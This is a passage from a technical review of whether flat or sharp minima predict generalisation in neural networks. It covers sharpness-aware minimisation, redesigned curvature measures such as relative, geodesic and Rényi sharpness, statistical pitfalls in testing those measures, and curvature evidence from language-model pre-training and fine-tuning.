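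- *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) reports that in a synthetic problem SAM first shrinks the first-layer weights and then aligns them with the true solution, as SGD does when noise is added to the labels.

Several of these may be true at once. They also make it less surprising that SAM can reach a solution that generalises even when some of the flattest solutions do not, as Wen and colleagues found.

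SAM does not lower every measure of sharpness. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* compares training methods with the same initial weights and data order, over ten random seeds. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, SAM raised test accuracy from 72.0% to 79.4% but also doubled relative flatness, a measure of the last layer's curvature adjusted for the size of its weights. Despite the name, higher values mean a sharper minimum. Data augmentation raised accuracy to 88.6% and increased relative flatness 84-fold. Part of that increase in relative flatness may come from the cross-entropy, because the augmented networks fitted about 99% of the training images instead of all of them and were probably less confident. Even so, a method can improve accuracy while making a network sharper by this measure.

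### Penalising curvature directly

If low curvature itself improves generalisation, adding a curvature penalty to the training loss should help. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, tried three ways of doing this in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Neither adding random noise to the weights nor penalising the trace of the Hessian helped much. Penalising only the trace of the Gauss–Newton matrix G improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.6%. The full trace also includes the trace of R, the rest of the Hessian, and penalising R appears to be harmful.

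The trace of G equals the average squared length of the gradient on a single example when the labels are drawn from the network's own predictions. It is therefore nearly the same as tr(C), which SAM penalises when m is small. So both successful methods reduce gradient variance, and the evidence favours lowering the Gauss–Newton trace rather than λmax or the full Hessian trace.

*Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (2023) suggests instead that weight noise works poorly because it gives a noisy estimate of the trace penalty. To reduce this noise, the paper averages the gradients at w + u and w − u for each random perturbation u, which cancels the first-order term. Noisy estimates could explain the weak results with ordinary weight noise, but they are a less convincing explanation for the direct trace penalty, which has no first-order term. Dauphin and colleagues also found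 no difference when they estimated that penalty from two random samples rather than one.

Dauphin and colleagues then penalised the length of the gradient directly, which SAM does only approximately. The penalty helped networks with GELU activations, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and hurt networks with ReLUs, although both reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet without it. The update contains Hg, the product of the Hessian and the gradient. A ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at its kink, so the computed product omits much of R, the part of the Hessian that depends on the network's second derivatives. When they gave the ReLU an artificial second derivative, used only in computing the update, it nearly matched GELU. When they set GELU's second derivative to zero, it did about as badly as ReLU. For any given weights, neither change altered the network's output or the value of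 the penalty. The benefit therefore depends on how the penalty changes the updates during training, which the curvature of the final network can't fully capture.

### Pushing networks away from flat minima

The opposite intervention is to reward sharpness. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) first studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training set and only much later begins to generalise. They measured relative flatness, on which higher values mean a sharper minimum. In a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, it stayed high during memorisation and fell sharply when generalisation began. They then added a loss term that pushed networks towards high values. This delayed generalisation in three settings where grokking doesn't normally occur: residual networks on CIFAR-10, vision transformers on ImageNet and language models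 on a sentiment task. Han and colleagues conclude that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalisation.

The weak point is the term they added. To save computation, they used an upper bound on relative flatness instead of the measure itself. For one example, the bound is

‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − Σ p_c²)

where W holds the last layer's weights, h is the input to that layer and p_c is the predicted probability of class c. Increasing it encourages larger weights, larger features and less certain predictions, any of which could interfere with learning.

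*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that adding the same vector to every class's weights can increase the bound without limit, even though it shifts all the logits equally and so leaves the predictions and the exact relative flatness unchanged. With two classes and one feature, weights of 1 and −1 give ‖W‖² = 2, while the equivalent weights 11 and 9 give 202. In 45 paired tests on arithmetic and image models, one training step with the bound as a penalty changed the predictions of equivalent networks differently. The difference disappeared when Opazo first subtracted the average weight vector from each class's weights.

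In longer runs on CIFAR-10, these penalties could still substantially suppress generalisation, and the effect was reversible. Han and colleagues' argument from grokking depends on a delay in generalisation that specifically follows memorisation, and the evidence for that was less consistent.

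## Measures redesigned to predict better, and their tests

Ordinary sharpness predicts generalisation in some collections of networks but not in others. Some researchers have responded by redesigning the measure rather than giving up the conjecture that sharpness is related to generalisation. Most redesigns aim to fix a mathematical defect, usually that the original measure can change while the network's function stays the same. Fixing the defect does not guarantee better predictions, so every redesign also needs an empirical test.

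### Relative flatness

Relative flatness, which Han and colleagues used in their grokking experiments, starts from the data instead of the weights. In *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020), Petzka and colleagues treat the inputs to one layer of the network as features and split the generalisation gap into two parts. The first, representativeness, measures how well small regions around the training examples in feature space approximate the data distribution. The second, feature robustness, measures how much the loss rises when the features shift slightly.

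Feature robustness leads back to the Hessian. Let W be the layer's weight matrix and h its vector of d features. Shift the features by ρAh, where A is a random rotation. Then

W(h + ρAh) = (W + ρWA)h

so shifting the features has the same effect as perturbing the weights. Averaging the quadratic approximation over all rotations gives ρ²/(2d) times

Σ ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ tr(H_st)

Relative flatness is this sum over all pairs of units in the layer, where w_s is the vector of weights into unit s and H_st is the block of second derivatives with respect to w_s and w_t. Larger values mean a sharper minimum. In linear regression, the Hessian depends only on the inputs, so relative flatness is proportional to the squared length of the weight vector, the penalty used in ridge regression.

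Petzka and colleagues describe relative flatness as invariant to rescaling whole layers and single neurons. This is true for the units of the measured layer, because the inner products and the curvatures change by factors that cancel, but not for the units that feed the layer. Suppose a single output unit has features (1, 1) and weights (1, 1). Under squared error, its relative flatness is 2 × 2 = 4. If the first feature grows to 10 and its weight shrinks to 0.1, the output stays the same but the relative flatness rises to about 102.

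The link to generalisation also requires locally constant labels, meaning that a small shift in the features never changes the correct label. *FAM* (2023), which uses relative flatness as a training penalty, states that under this assumption relative flatness exactly describes feature robustness at a local minimum. In the original tests, relative flatness predicted generalisation on CIFAR-10 better than earlier flatness measures. Later evidence is less favourable, since data augmentation made a ResNet-18 both more accurate and much sharper by this measure, as described earlier.

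Confidence is one likely reason. For the last layer of a classifier, the sum for one example simplifies to

‖h‖² Σ p_c ‖w_c − w̄‖²

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c and w̄ = Σ p_c w_c is the average weight vector. As the network becomes certain, w̄ approaches the weights of the predicted class and the measure goes to zero. With two classes, weights of 1 and −1 and a single feature of 1, it is 0.42. Multiplying the weights by five leaves the predicted class unchanged and lowers the measure to 0.0045. Relative flatness therefore has the same problem with growing logits as adaptive sharpness.

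Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, adapt relative flatness to convolutional networks. They consider networks whose last convolution feeds a global average pooling layer, which averages each channel over the image before the softmax turns the results into probabilities. Each logit is then linear in the convolution's weights, so the trace for one example has an exact formula:

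‖h̄‖² (1 − Σ p_c²)

where h̄ is the average of the image patches that the kernels cover. This removes the random error of the usual trace estimators at little cost. Taleghani and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between their measure and the generalisation gap. They also propose it as a signal for when to stop training.

The formula is exact only for the last block of the network, and its value still depends on the network's confidence. With ten classes, raising the top probability from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the second factor from 0.19 to 0.02. An exact trace is unlikely to solve the problem by itself, because estimation error was not the main reason sharpness failed in earlier studies.

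### The symmetry inside attention

Transformers have a symmetry that adaptive sharpness ignores. An attention layer multiplies the vector at each position in a sequence by a query matrix Q and by a key matrix K. The inner products of the resulting queries and keys determine how strongly each position draws on the others. These products depend only on QKᵀ, and for any invertible matrix A,

(QA⁻¹)(KAᵀ)ᵀ = QKᵀ

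The value and output matrices, which carry information from one position to another, have the same freedom. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) calculate that these two symmetries make half the weights redundant in a layer with a single attention head and square matrices. With 12 smaller heads the share is only about 4%, but each head of width 64 still has 4,096 free dimensions between Q and K. If each query coordinate could only be rescaled, there would be 64.

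Adaptive sharpness corrects for rescaling but not for mixing. Take a toy model whose output is the inner product of two query weights and two key weights, and fit it to a target of 2 under squared error. At an exact fit, the rescaled Hessian H̃ has one non-zero eigenvalue:

| Query weights | Key weights | Output | Eigenvalue of H̃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) | 2 | 8 |
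| (10, 10) | (10, −9.8) | 2 | 39,208 |

A suitable invertible matrix A can turn any row into any other, so the choice of A can make adaptive sharpness arbitrarily large here without changing the function. Dinh and colleagues had shown the same for ordinary sharpness.

### Geodesic sharpness

Da Silva and colleagues propose measuring sharpness on a quotient space, in which all weight settings related by a symmetry form a single point. For example, in the two-weight network with output w₂w₁x, the solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, which becomes one point of the quotient space.

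First, choose a rule for the length of a perturbation that gives the same answer everywhere on the curve, such as √((δ₁/w₁)² + (δ₂/w₂)²). Next, discard the part of each perturbation that runs along the curve, since it doesn't change the function. The perturbations that remain change both weights by the same proportion. Finally, follow a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line under the chosen rule. Here both weights keep growing at a constant rate, so they end up multiplied by e^b instead of 1 + b. The geodesic sharpness is the largest rise in loss that perturbations of length up to ρ can produce:

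½(e^(√2 ρ) − 1)²

At ρ = 0.5, this measure is 0.53 for both solutions. Adaptive sharpness uses a straight-line path and gives 0.35. The two measures agree when ρ is small.

For attention, a suitable squared length for a change ΔQ is tr((QᵀQ)⁻¹ΔQᵀΔQ), and the same expression applies to K, with K in place of Q. Da Silva and colleagues also try a mixed rule, which measures how much each change alters the product QKᵀ by adding the squared sizes of ΔQKᵀ and QΔKᵀ. No exact formula for the geodesics is known in either case, so they use a second-order approximation.

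They compared both versions with worst-case adaptive sharpness on three collections of models. A positive τ means that flatter models tended to have smaller generalisation gaps.

| Models | Adaptive | Geodesic, first rule | Geodesic, mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal linear networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| 72 CLIP models, ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models, MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

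Geodesic sharpness had the stronger correlation every time, but the sign of the correlation varied between models. Flatter BERT models generalised better, whereas flatter CLIP models and diagonal networks generalised worse. For CLIP, τ was −0.71, so the sharper model had the smaller generalisation gap in about 85% of pairs. Geodesic sharpness would be a useful predictor here if one knew in advance that sharper was better. da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the changing sign limits the measure's use for prediction.

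The theory of simple models explains the sign in the diagonal networks. With whitened inputs and a close fit, geodesic sharpness under the first rule is proportional to the square of the largest coefficient. In this experiment, 90% of the true coefficients were zero. This favours solutions with a few large coefficients, which are the sharpest by this measure. The sign should reverse if all the inputs matter about equally. Under the mixed rule, the corresponding formula is ρ times the distance between the learned coefficients and the least-squares solution, which depends more on how far training has progressed than on curvature.

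For CLIP, even the baseline depends on the set-up, since Andriushchenko and colleagues found weakly positive correlations for adaptive sharpness in the same collection. The BERT result is the most encouraging for the usual conjecture. With 35 models, chance would produce a τ outside ±0.23 about one time in 20. But these models score almost the same on MNLI, so the HANS test would have been more informative.

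In an ablation on the BERT models, the corrected length mattered most under both rules. Following a curved path instead of a straight line added little under the first rule but was essential under the mixed one.

### Rényi sharpness

In *Rényi Sharpness*, Zhang and colleagues argue that what matters is how unevenly the curvature is spread over the eigenvalues. They divide each eigenvalue of one layer's Hessian by the trace, which gives fractions pᵢ that add up to 1, and compute the Rényi entropy of order a:

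S_a = (1/(1 − a)) log Σ pᵢ^a

The Rényi sharpness is −S_a, where S_a is the Rényi entropy of order a of the Hessian eigenspectrum. The entropy is largest when all eigenvalues are equal, so an even spectrum counts as flat. Orders above 1 emphasise the largest eigenvalues, and orders below 1 give more weight to the small ones.

Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant and compensating in another layer scales all of the first layer's eigenvalues by the same factor, so the fractions don't change. This invariance doesn't extend to the spectrum of the whole network, to rescaling single units or to the mixing symmetry of attention. The measure also doesn't depend on the overall amount of curvature, so a layer with a thousand eigenvalues of 100 counts as equally flat as one with a thousand eigenvalues of 0.1.

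Computing the entropy requires only tr(H) and tr(H^a), which stochastic Lanczos quadrature can estimate without computing each eigenvalue. At order a = 0.5, the second trace is the sum of the eigenvalues' square roots, and the square root function is steep near zero, where most of the eigenvalues lie. Zhang and colleagues replace any negative eigenvalues with their absolute values.

Networks A and B from the first section show how much this measure differs from the Bayesian ones. The two networks have almost the same trace, but nearly all of A's curvature is in ten directions, while B's is spread evenly over 1,000.

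| Summary | A | B | Predicted to generalise better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi sharpness, order 0.5 | −3.7 | −6.9 | B |
| Rényi sharpness, order 1.5 | −2.3 | −6.9 | B |
| Effective number of parameters | 20 | 500 | A |

The exponential of the entropy counts the directions that share the curvature. It is 39 or 10 for A, depending on the order of the entropy, and 1,000 for B. Both approaches therefore count directions, but a high count predicts better generalisation under one and worse generalisation under the other.

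Yet Shoham and colleagues found a τ of 0.84 for the soft rank, which is the same sum as the effective number of parameters, and Zhang and colleagues also report strong correlations. Both results are possible because real networks differ in their trace as well as in how it is distributed. If a change in training cuts A's ten large eigenvalues from 10 to 1 and leaves the rest alone, the effective number of parameters falls from 20 to 19 and the Rényi count at order 0.5 rises from 39 to 155, so both measures predict an improvement. A test that separates the two measures would need pairs of networks like A and B, with similar traces but different concentrations of curvature.

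Rényi sharpness correlated with the generalisation gap more strongly than older measures did on CIFAR and TinyImageNet. However, Zhang and colleagues varied the Rényi order and plotted whichever version had the highest correlation. They also measured both individual layers and the whole network, which gave the method many chances to do well. They searched over the radius for SAM's measure and its adaptive version too, which makes the comparison somewhat fairer.

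They do offer a rule for choosing the order from the spectrum alone. It recommends an order below 1 when a middle group of eigenvalues lies between the bulk and the outliers, and above 1 otherwise. The best-correlating order was on the recommended side of 1 in 1,451 of 1,630 cases (89%). This suggests that a rule fixed in advance could work, but the headline correlations do not show how well it would predict generalisation.

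The theory gives little independent support. In one of their two bounds, the entropy appears as −½S_a, added to a constant and a logarithm. For a layer with a million weights, the entropy can't exceed log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, so it can change that sum by at most 6.9 nats. A term this small, compared with the thousands of nats in Dziugaite and Roy's divergences, can hardly explain large differences in generalisation.

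Zhang and colleagues also built a training method on the measure and compared its test accuracy with that of SGD and SAM over five runs:

| Network and data | SGD | SAM | Rényi method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 72.6% | 74.9% | 75.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 83.6% | 83.7% |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 59.6% | 60.7% | 63.3% |

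In six comparisons on CIFAR, the gains over SAM ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. On TinyImageNet, the gain was 2.6 points over SAM but only 0.8 over adaptive SAM. These gains are weak evidence about Rényi sharpness itself, because the method replaces the Hessian with the squared entries of the average gradient to save computation. The method may simply be SAM with a better choice of radius, since its perturbation also lies along the gradient but has a length that depends on how unevenly the gradient is spread over the weights. For orders below 1, the perturbation's direction is reversed.

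### Quotient and Fisher-based sharpness

Some flat directions come from a network's parameterisation rather than the function it computes, as *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) explains for networks with one hidden layer. Miyagawa removes these directions before taking the trace. For a network that fits its data exactly under squared error, this quotient flatness equals the squared gradient of the output on the quotient space, averaged over the training examples. Quotient flatness limits how steeply the output can change with the inputs, and this smoothness leads to the generalisation bounds mentioned earlier.

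Miyagawa also proves that the quotient flatness is at most 2B/η at any such solution where SGD with step size η and batch size B is stable. Stable here means that one step does not, on average, enlarge small displacements. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20 for single examples and 20,000 for batches of 1,000, so it constrains large-batch training very little. The test used a network with ten hidden units and 25 training examples. The limit held for all 11 stable combinations of step size and batch size, as the theorem guarantees. The experiment checks the calculation, but not whether quotient flatness can rank networks by generalisation.

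*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* instead measures curvature relative to the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly small changes in the weights alter the predicted probabilities. For cross-entropy this matrix equals the Gauss–Newton matrix G, provided both use the same inputs. The measure is tr(G⁻¹H), and at a minimum it does not change under any smooth reparameterisation. But since H = G + R,

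tr(G⁻¹H) = k + tr(G⁻¹R)

where k is the number of weights. The first term is the same for every network with the same architecture, so the measure can distinguish between such networks only through R, the part of the Hessian that depends on their errors.

G has no inverse in most large networks, and computing it in full is too expensive. The experiments therefore use only the diagonal entries and add a small constant ε:

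Σ Hᵢᵢ/(Gᵢᵢ + ε)

If R is small, this is nearly the diagonal version of the soft rank, with ε in place of the weight decay. That version had a τ of 0.68 in Shoham and colleagues' tests, so the practical measure may predict generalisation for a different reason from the one that motivated it. The measure is also only approximately invariant, as the paper acknowledges.

The paper reports that the measure tracked generalisation better than the ordinary trace did. The tests covered one small network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, with two optimisers, three batch sizes and four learning rates. In theory, the measure should grow in proportion to η/B, so smaller batches should give sharper networks. This prediction needs explaining because smaller batches usually improve generalisation, which would make the sharper networks the better ones.

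### Choosing a measure after seeing the results

A researcher who redesigns a sharpness measure can choose the layer, the radius, the order of an entropy, the rule for measuring length and whether to normalise the logits. Each choice may have a good mathematical reason, but there are many combinations, and researchers usually know how the networks performed before they choose one.

*The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (Gabdullin, 2025) proposes the ratio of the most negative eigenvalue to the largest positive one as a criterion. A ratio closer to zero should mean better generalisation. The ratio has an advantage over λmax, which kept falling in these experiments when training continued long after accuracy had levelled off. Selecting a ResNet-20 checkpoint by this ratio gave 56.9% accuracy on a related dataset, against 55.4% for the checkpoint with the lowest λmax. For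 a vision transformer, the figures were 56.8% and 56.4%.

But another vision transformer reached 82% accuracy on a new version of the ImageNet test set even though its spectrum had a large negative part, a sign of poor training under the criterion. Gabdullin attributes such spectra to operations on the gradients during training and excludes networks whose ratio is below −0.6. The natural cutoff would have been −1, the value for a symmetric spectrum, but Gabdullin added a margin because an earlier ResNet-18 had reached −0.73. The exclusion may be justified, but it removes the kind of network on which the criterion failed. A fair test of the cutoff requires networks that were not used to set it.

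Choosing the best of many measures can produce a noticeable correlation by chance. Suppose researchers try 20 unrelated measures, none with any predictive value, on 35 models, and accept a correlation of either sign. The strongest τ will exceed 0.25 in absolute value about half the time, close to the 0.28 reported for one version of geodesic sharpness on BERT. Selection of this kind could not plausibly produce a τ of −0.71 among 72 independent models.

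The models in a collection are rarely independent, however. If they differ mainly in one setting, such as the learning rate, the number of separate tests is closer to the number of model families than to the number of models. With three families, a measure whose correlation with generalisation had a random sign in each would still have the same sign in all three a quarter of the time. The sign for geodesic sharpness differed between families. Reusing the same CLIP models, BERT models and CIFAR-10 ResNets adds to the problem, because researchers design each new measure knowing where the previous ones failed.

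A stronger test would fix the measure's formula, its settings and the expected sign of its correlation with test error before anyone looks at those errors. It would then apply the measure to new architectures and datasets, and compare its predictions with those based only on the learning rate, weight decay and other training settings. Rényi sharpness could be tested this way using its existing rule for choosing the order, but geodesic sharpness would first need a rule for predicting the sign.

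## Evidence from language models

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and it usually sees most of that text only once. The loss on each new batch, computed before the model learns from it, is then an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen text. Training and test loss are therefore almost equal, which leaves almost no gap for the bounds and criteria covered earlier to explain. Even Akaike's criterion, which counts every weight in full, gives a gap of only about 0.0003 nats per token for a model with a billion weights and three trillion training tokens.

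Curvature could still predict how well the model does on later tasks, how much it forgets during fine-tuning, and how well it tolerates noise or rounding in its weights. The last two are forms of robustness to weight changes, which curvature measures almost by definition, since moving the weights by Δ from a minimum raises the loss by about ½ΔᵀHΔ. No such formula links curvature to accuracy on a new task.

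The generalisation gap returns when a transformer sees a limited dataset many times. Lintilhac and Shaikh study this case using sums of parities. In their hand-built transformer, the Hessian trace grows at most in proportion to ωD³, where ω is the number of parities and D the number of bits in each, so doubling D raises the limit eightfold. They offer this growth as a reason why transformers struggle to learn some functions that they can express. They also derive an error bound for the parity of T bits, which grows linearly with T if the model writes out intermediate steps and exponentially if it answers directly. The trace limit for a single parity grows only as T³, so the exponential growth presumably comes from another part of the bound. Comparing the two upper bounds doesn't establish which model has the lower error. The hand-built transformer also differs greatly from a practical language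 model, as it has one attention head and no layer normalisation.

### Equal loss, different accuracy on later tasks

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether curvature distinguishes models that have the same pre-training loss. They trained transformers with 2 million to 730 million parameters to fill in masked words in three simplified languages. One language came from a random grammar, one from a chain of hidden states, and one from an existing language model, with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. They could generate unlimited text and calculate the lowest possible loss, so they trained the models until their loss was close to that minimum. In most downstream tasks, a linear classifier had to recover a hidden property of a sentence, such as part of its grammatical structure, from the model's internal representations.

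These are two of the comparisons on the random grammar:

| Models with almost equal pre-training loss | Hessian trace | Accuracy on a later task |
|---|---|---|
| 235 million parameters, ordinary training | 8.0 | 55.7% |
| Same architecture, adversarial training | 19.3 | 50.2% |
| Larger transformer | 12.6 | 50.5% |
| Smaller transformer | 19.8 | 40.4% |

In a third comparison, training continued after the loss had stopped improving. The trace of the Hessian kept falling, and accuracy rose by 1.6% on the grammar and 4.0% on the hidden-state language.

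Liu and colleagues explain the falling trace by gradient noise. At the lowest possible loss, the covariance C of single-example gradients equals the Hessian H. SGD's preference for points where batch gradients are small, described earlier, then becomes a penalty of (η/4B) tr(H) for step size η and batch size B. In Xu and colleagues' networks, where SGD favoured sharp solutions, uneven label noise made C and H differ. Liu and colleagues' theorem covers SGD, but they trained their models with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

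Flatness provably helps in one small case, a one-layer transformer without biases trained to fill in a missing bracket in a balanced string. Some perfect solutions rely on random features, but the flattest ones count unmatched brackets, a method that also works on unbalanced strings.

The experiments are weaker evidence for the link. The adversarial training included an objective designed to reduce accuracy on later tasks, and it may have raised the trace as a side effect. The other comparisons vary model size and training time, and many other properties change steadily with both. Each comparison uses a handful of pre-training runs. For the two artificial languages, the later tasks use the same kind of text as pre-training.

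Larger networks can also differ from one another at the same loss. Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, found that language models trained with different batch sizes had systematically different internal activations at the same loss, though they did not measure the Hessian.

### Longer pre-training can make models more fragile

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but after both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, it did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. They averaged over three fine-tuning runs, but all the checkpoints came from one pre-training run. They did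 not see the effect in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

In the OLMo-1B run, the learning rate was also lower at the later checkpoint. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, reducing the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added Gaussian noise to each weight, scaled to that weight's spread at initialisation. The same amount of noise did more damage to models trained for longer. With enough noise, more pre-training eventually made the perturbed model worse, even though the unperturbed one kept improving.

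Fine-tuning had a similar effect at a fixed learning rate. With the best learning rate for each new task, longer pre-training still eventually increased the loss on text like the pre-training data in four of six tasks, but it worsened performance on the new task in only two.

A simple model explains why learning more can increase sensitivity. A two-layer linear network learns a d × d matrix, picking up its singular values one at a time from the largest down. Learning a singular value s lowers the loss by s². If the layers are balanced, noise of variance σ² on every weight raises the expected loss by a constant plus

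2dσ² Σ s

where the sum runs over the singular values learned so far. Each newly learned value therefore makes the network sharper, and helps the noisy network only if s is greater than 2dσ². With d = 100 and σ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.5. Learning a singular value of 0.3 lowers the loss of the clean network by 0.09 but raises that of the noisy network by 0.06. The network with the lowest loss is also the sharpest here, the reverse of the usual conjecture.

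Liu and colleagues found that more training made models flatter, but Springer and colleagues see no contradiction, because pre-training on web text rarely converges. Before convergence, a model is still learning features that add curvature. Once it has converged, gradient noise can move it towards flatter solutions with the same loss.

### Sharpness and the learning rate schedule

Most language models finish pre-training with a falling learning rate, which lowers the loss but also raises the ceiling of 2/η on λmax. To follow curvature in large models, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, avoid the Hessian altogether. They search along the optimiser's update direction u for the smallest step η_c that makes the loss rise, and call 2/η_c the critical sharpness. On a quadratic loss,

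2/η_c = uᵀHu / uᵀg

where g is the gradient. For plain gradient descent, this is an average of the eigenvalues weighted by the gradient's squared component along each eigenvector, so it can't exceed λmax. The search usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. In OLMo-2 7B, critical sharpness fell early in training and then rose for the rest of pre-training as the learning rate declined.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) measured how much a model's predictions change when Gaussian noise is added to its weights. For small noise, this sensitivity is proportional to the trace of the Gauss–Newton matrix G. Sensitivity rose during pre-training in all five models. In the two whose learning rate was constant until a final decay phase, it stayed level until the decay began, then rose sharply. In one of these, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting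 after fine-tuning increased at the same point.

Rofin and colleagues attribute the harm from long pre-training to learning-rate decay, though they acknowledge that their evidence does not establish causation. In Springer and colleagues' controlled runs, every model ended with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were more sensitive. The final learning rate therefore can't be the whole explanation, but longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so the effects of decay and of training on more tokens are hard to separate.

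In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Yano, Kiyono and colleagues pre-trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, either keeping the learning rate constant after warm-up or reducing it in various ways. With a constant rate, validation loss was higher than with the best decaying schedule, by 0.071 nats for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.127 nats for the 8-billion-parameter model. But after fine-tuning, the constant-rate models scored higher on average across three benchmarks, by 0.3 and 1.1 points respectively. Constant schedules also gave the best fine-tuned score in four further comparisons with more data or an extra training stage, by 0.7 to 1.4 points.

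In the 1-billion-parameter models, learning-rate decay made the Hessian trace two to three times as large. Across schedules, the trace correlated at −0.71 with the score after fine-tuning. However, Yano and colleagues compared only seven schedules at this size, and seven unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a correlation at least this strong about 7% of the time. The schedule also changes the loss and the weights in other ways, so the experiment is stronger evidence that constant learning rates help than that curvature is the reason.

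### Sharpness-aware minimisation in pre-training

SAM usually helps image classifiers, but it often makes language models worse. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) found that SAM typically had a higher validation loss than AdamW throughout pre-training, despite using more computation.

They traced the problem to the two parts of the Hessian, H = G + R. SAM adds a term proportional to Hg to the gradient g, and this term splits into Gg and Rg. The two were similar in size in vision transformers, but Gg was far larger in language models. A model can shrink G just by becoming more confident, whether or not its predictions are right. Their alternative, Functional-SAM, drops Gg by using perturbed weights only to compute the derivatives of the outputs and taking the prediction errors from the original weights. Combined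 with a perturbation adapted to AdamW's step sizes, it consistently improved validation loss over AdamW at several model sizes, including more than a billion parameters.

The comparison gave both methods the same number of steps, so AdamW used about half the computation. On text that a model sees only once, a lower validation loss also means a lower training loss, so Functional-SAM probably helps by improving optimisation rather than by closing a generalisation gap. But penalising G worked better in Dauphin and colleagues' image experiments, so the best part of the curvature to reduce may depend on the task.

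In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how pre-training with ordinary SAM affects forgetting during later fine-tuning. In more than 80 pre-training runs, they trained models of 20 to 150 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on code, mathematics, instructions and music. SAM's pre-training loss was similar to or higher than AdamW's, but SAM reduced forgetting. When they fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models to the same loss on code, the loss on the kind of text used in pre-training rose by about 0.5 for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model.

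Watts and colleagues also compared models with equal pre-training loss, because a flatter model might forget less simply because it has learned less, as in the linear network above. SAM still reduced forgetting. Higher learning rates and shorter decay phases had similar benefits, even where they raised the pre-training loss. All three changes also reduced the damage from storing weights in four bits.

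The same test on OLMo-2-1B used SAM only for a final 50 billion tokens. The average benchmark score before fine-tuning was 42.9 with SAM and 43.2 without it. SAM reduced forgetting by 22% to 35% on three fine-tuning datasets but did not help on the music dataset, where the small models had gained most. This comparison involves only two training runs.

Watts and colleagues also checked whether the quadratic formula explains the reduction in forgetting. For 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on code, they compared ½ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ was the actual change in the weights, with the measured rise in loss. The formula usually overestimated the rise, especially after long pre-training or with large fine-tuning steps, so it is more a rough upper limit than an accurate prediction. SAM and higher pre-training learning rates reduced the curvature along Δ, which makes curvature a plausible reason for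 the reduced forgetting. But this curvature is specific to each fine-tuning task, and a model's trace or λmax need not reflect it.

### Robust models are not always better

Retaining old abilities can conflict with learning new ones. Kalra and colleagues measured how far OLMo-2 7B could move along an update computed from a mixture of mathematics and ordinary text before its loss on various tasks rose. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the pre-training loss was about ten times as sharp along the update as the losses on other tasks. A mixture with about 70% ordinary text allowed the largest step that raised none of these losses. When they trained the model on different mixtures, the best compromise had about 60% ordinary text, close to the predicted 70%. But the model usually did best on school mathematics problems when the mixture had little ordinary text and the steps were large enough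 to raise the pre-training loss, while it did better on a test of general knowledge with smaller steps. Curvature therefore predicted how far the model could move without raising any of the losses, but whether a larger step was worthwhile depended on the task.

A lower λmax doesn't guarantee a lower test loss either. *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on Wikipedia text with a method designed to reach flat regions. In 400 steps, λmax fell from 1,475 to 27, nearly 20 times lower than with AdamW, but the validation loss was 0.1 nats higher. The flatter model therefore gave the correct next token about 10% less probability, as a geometric average. Likewise, among the fine-tuned BERT models discussed earlier, sharper ones often did better on a test for superficial reasoning.

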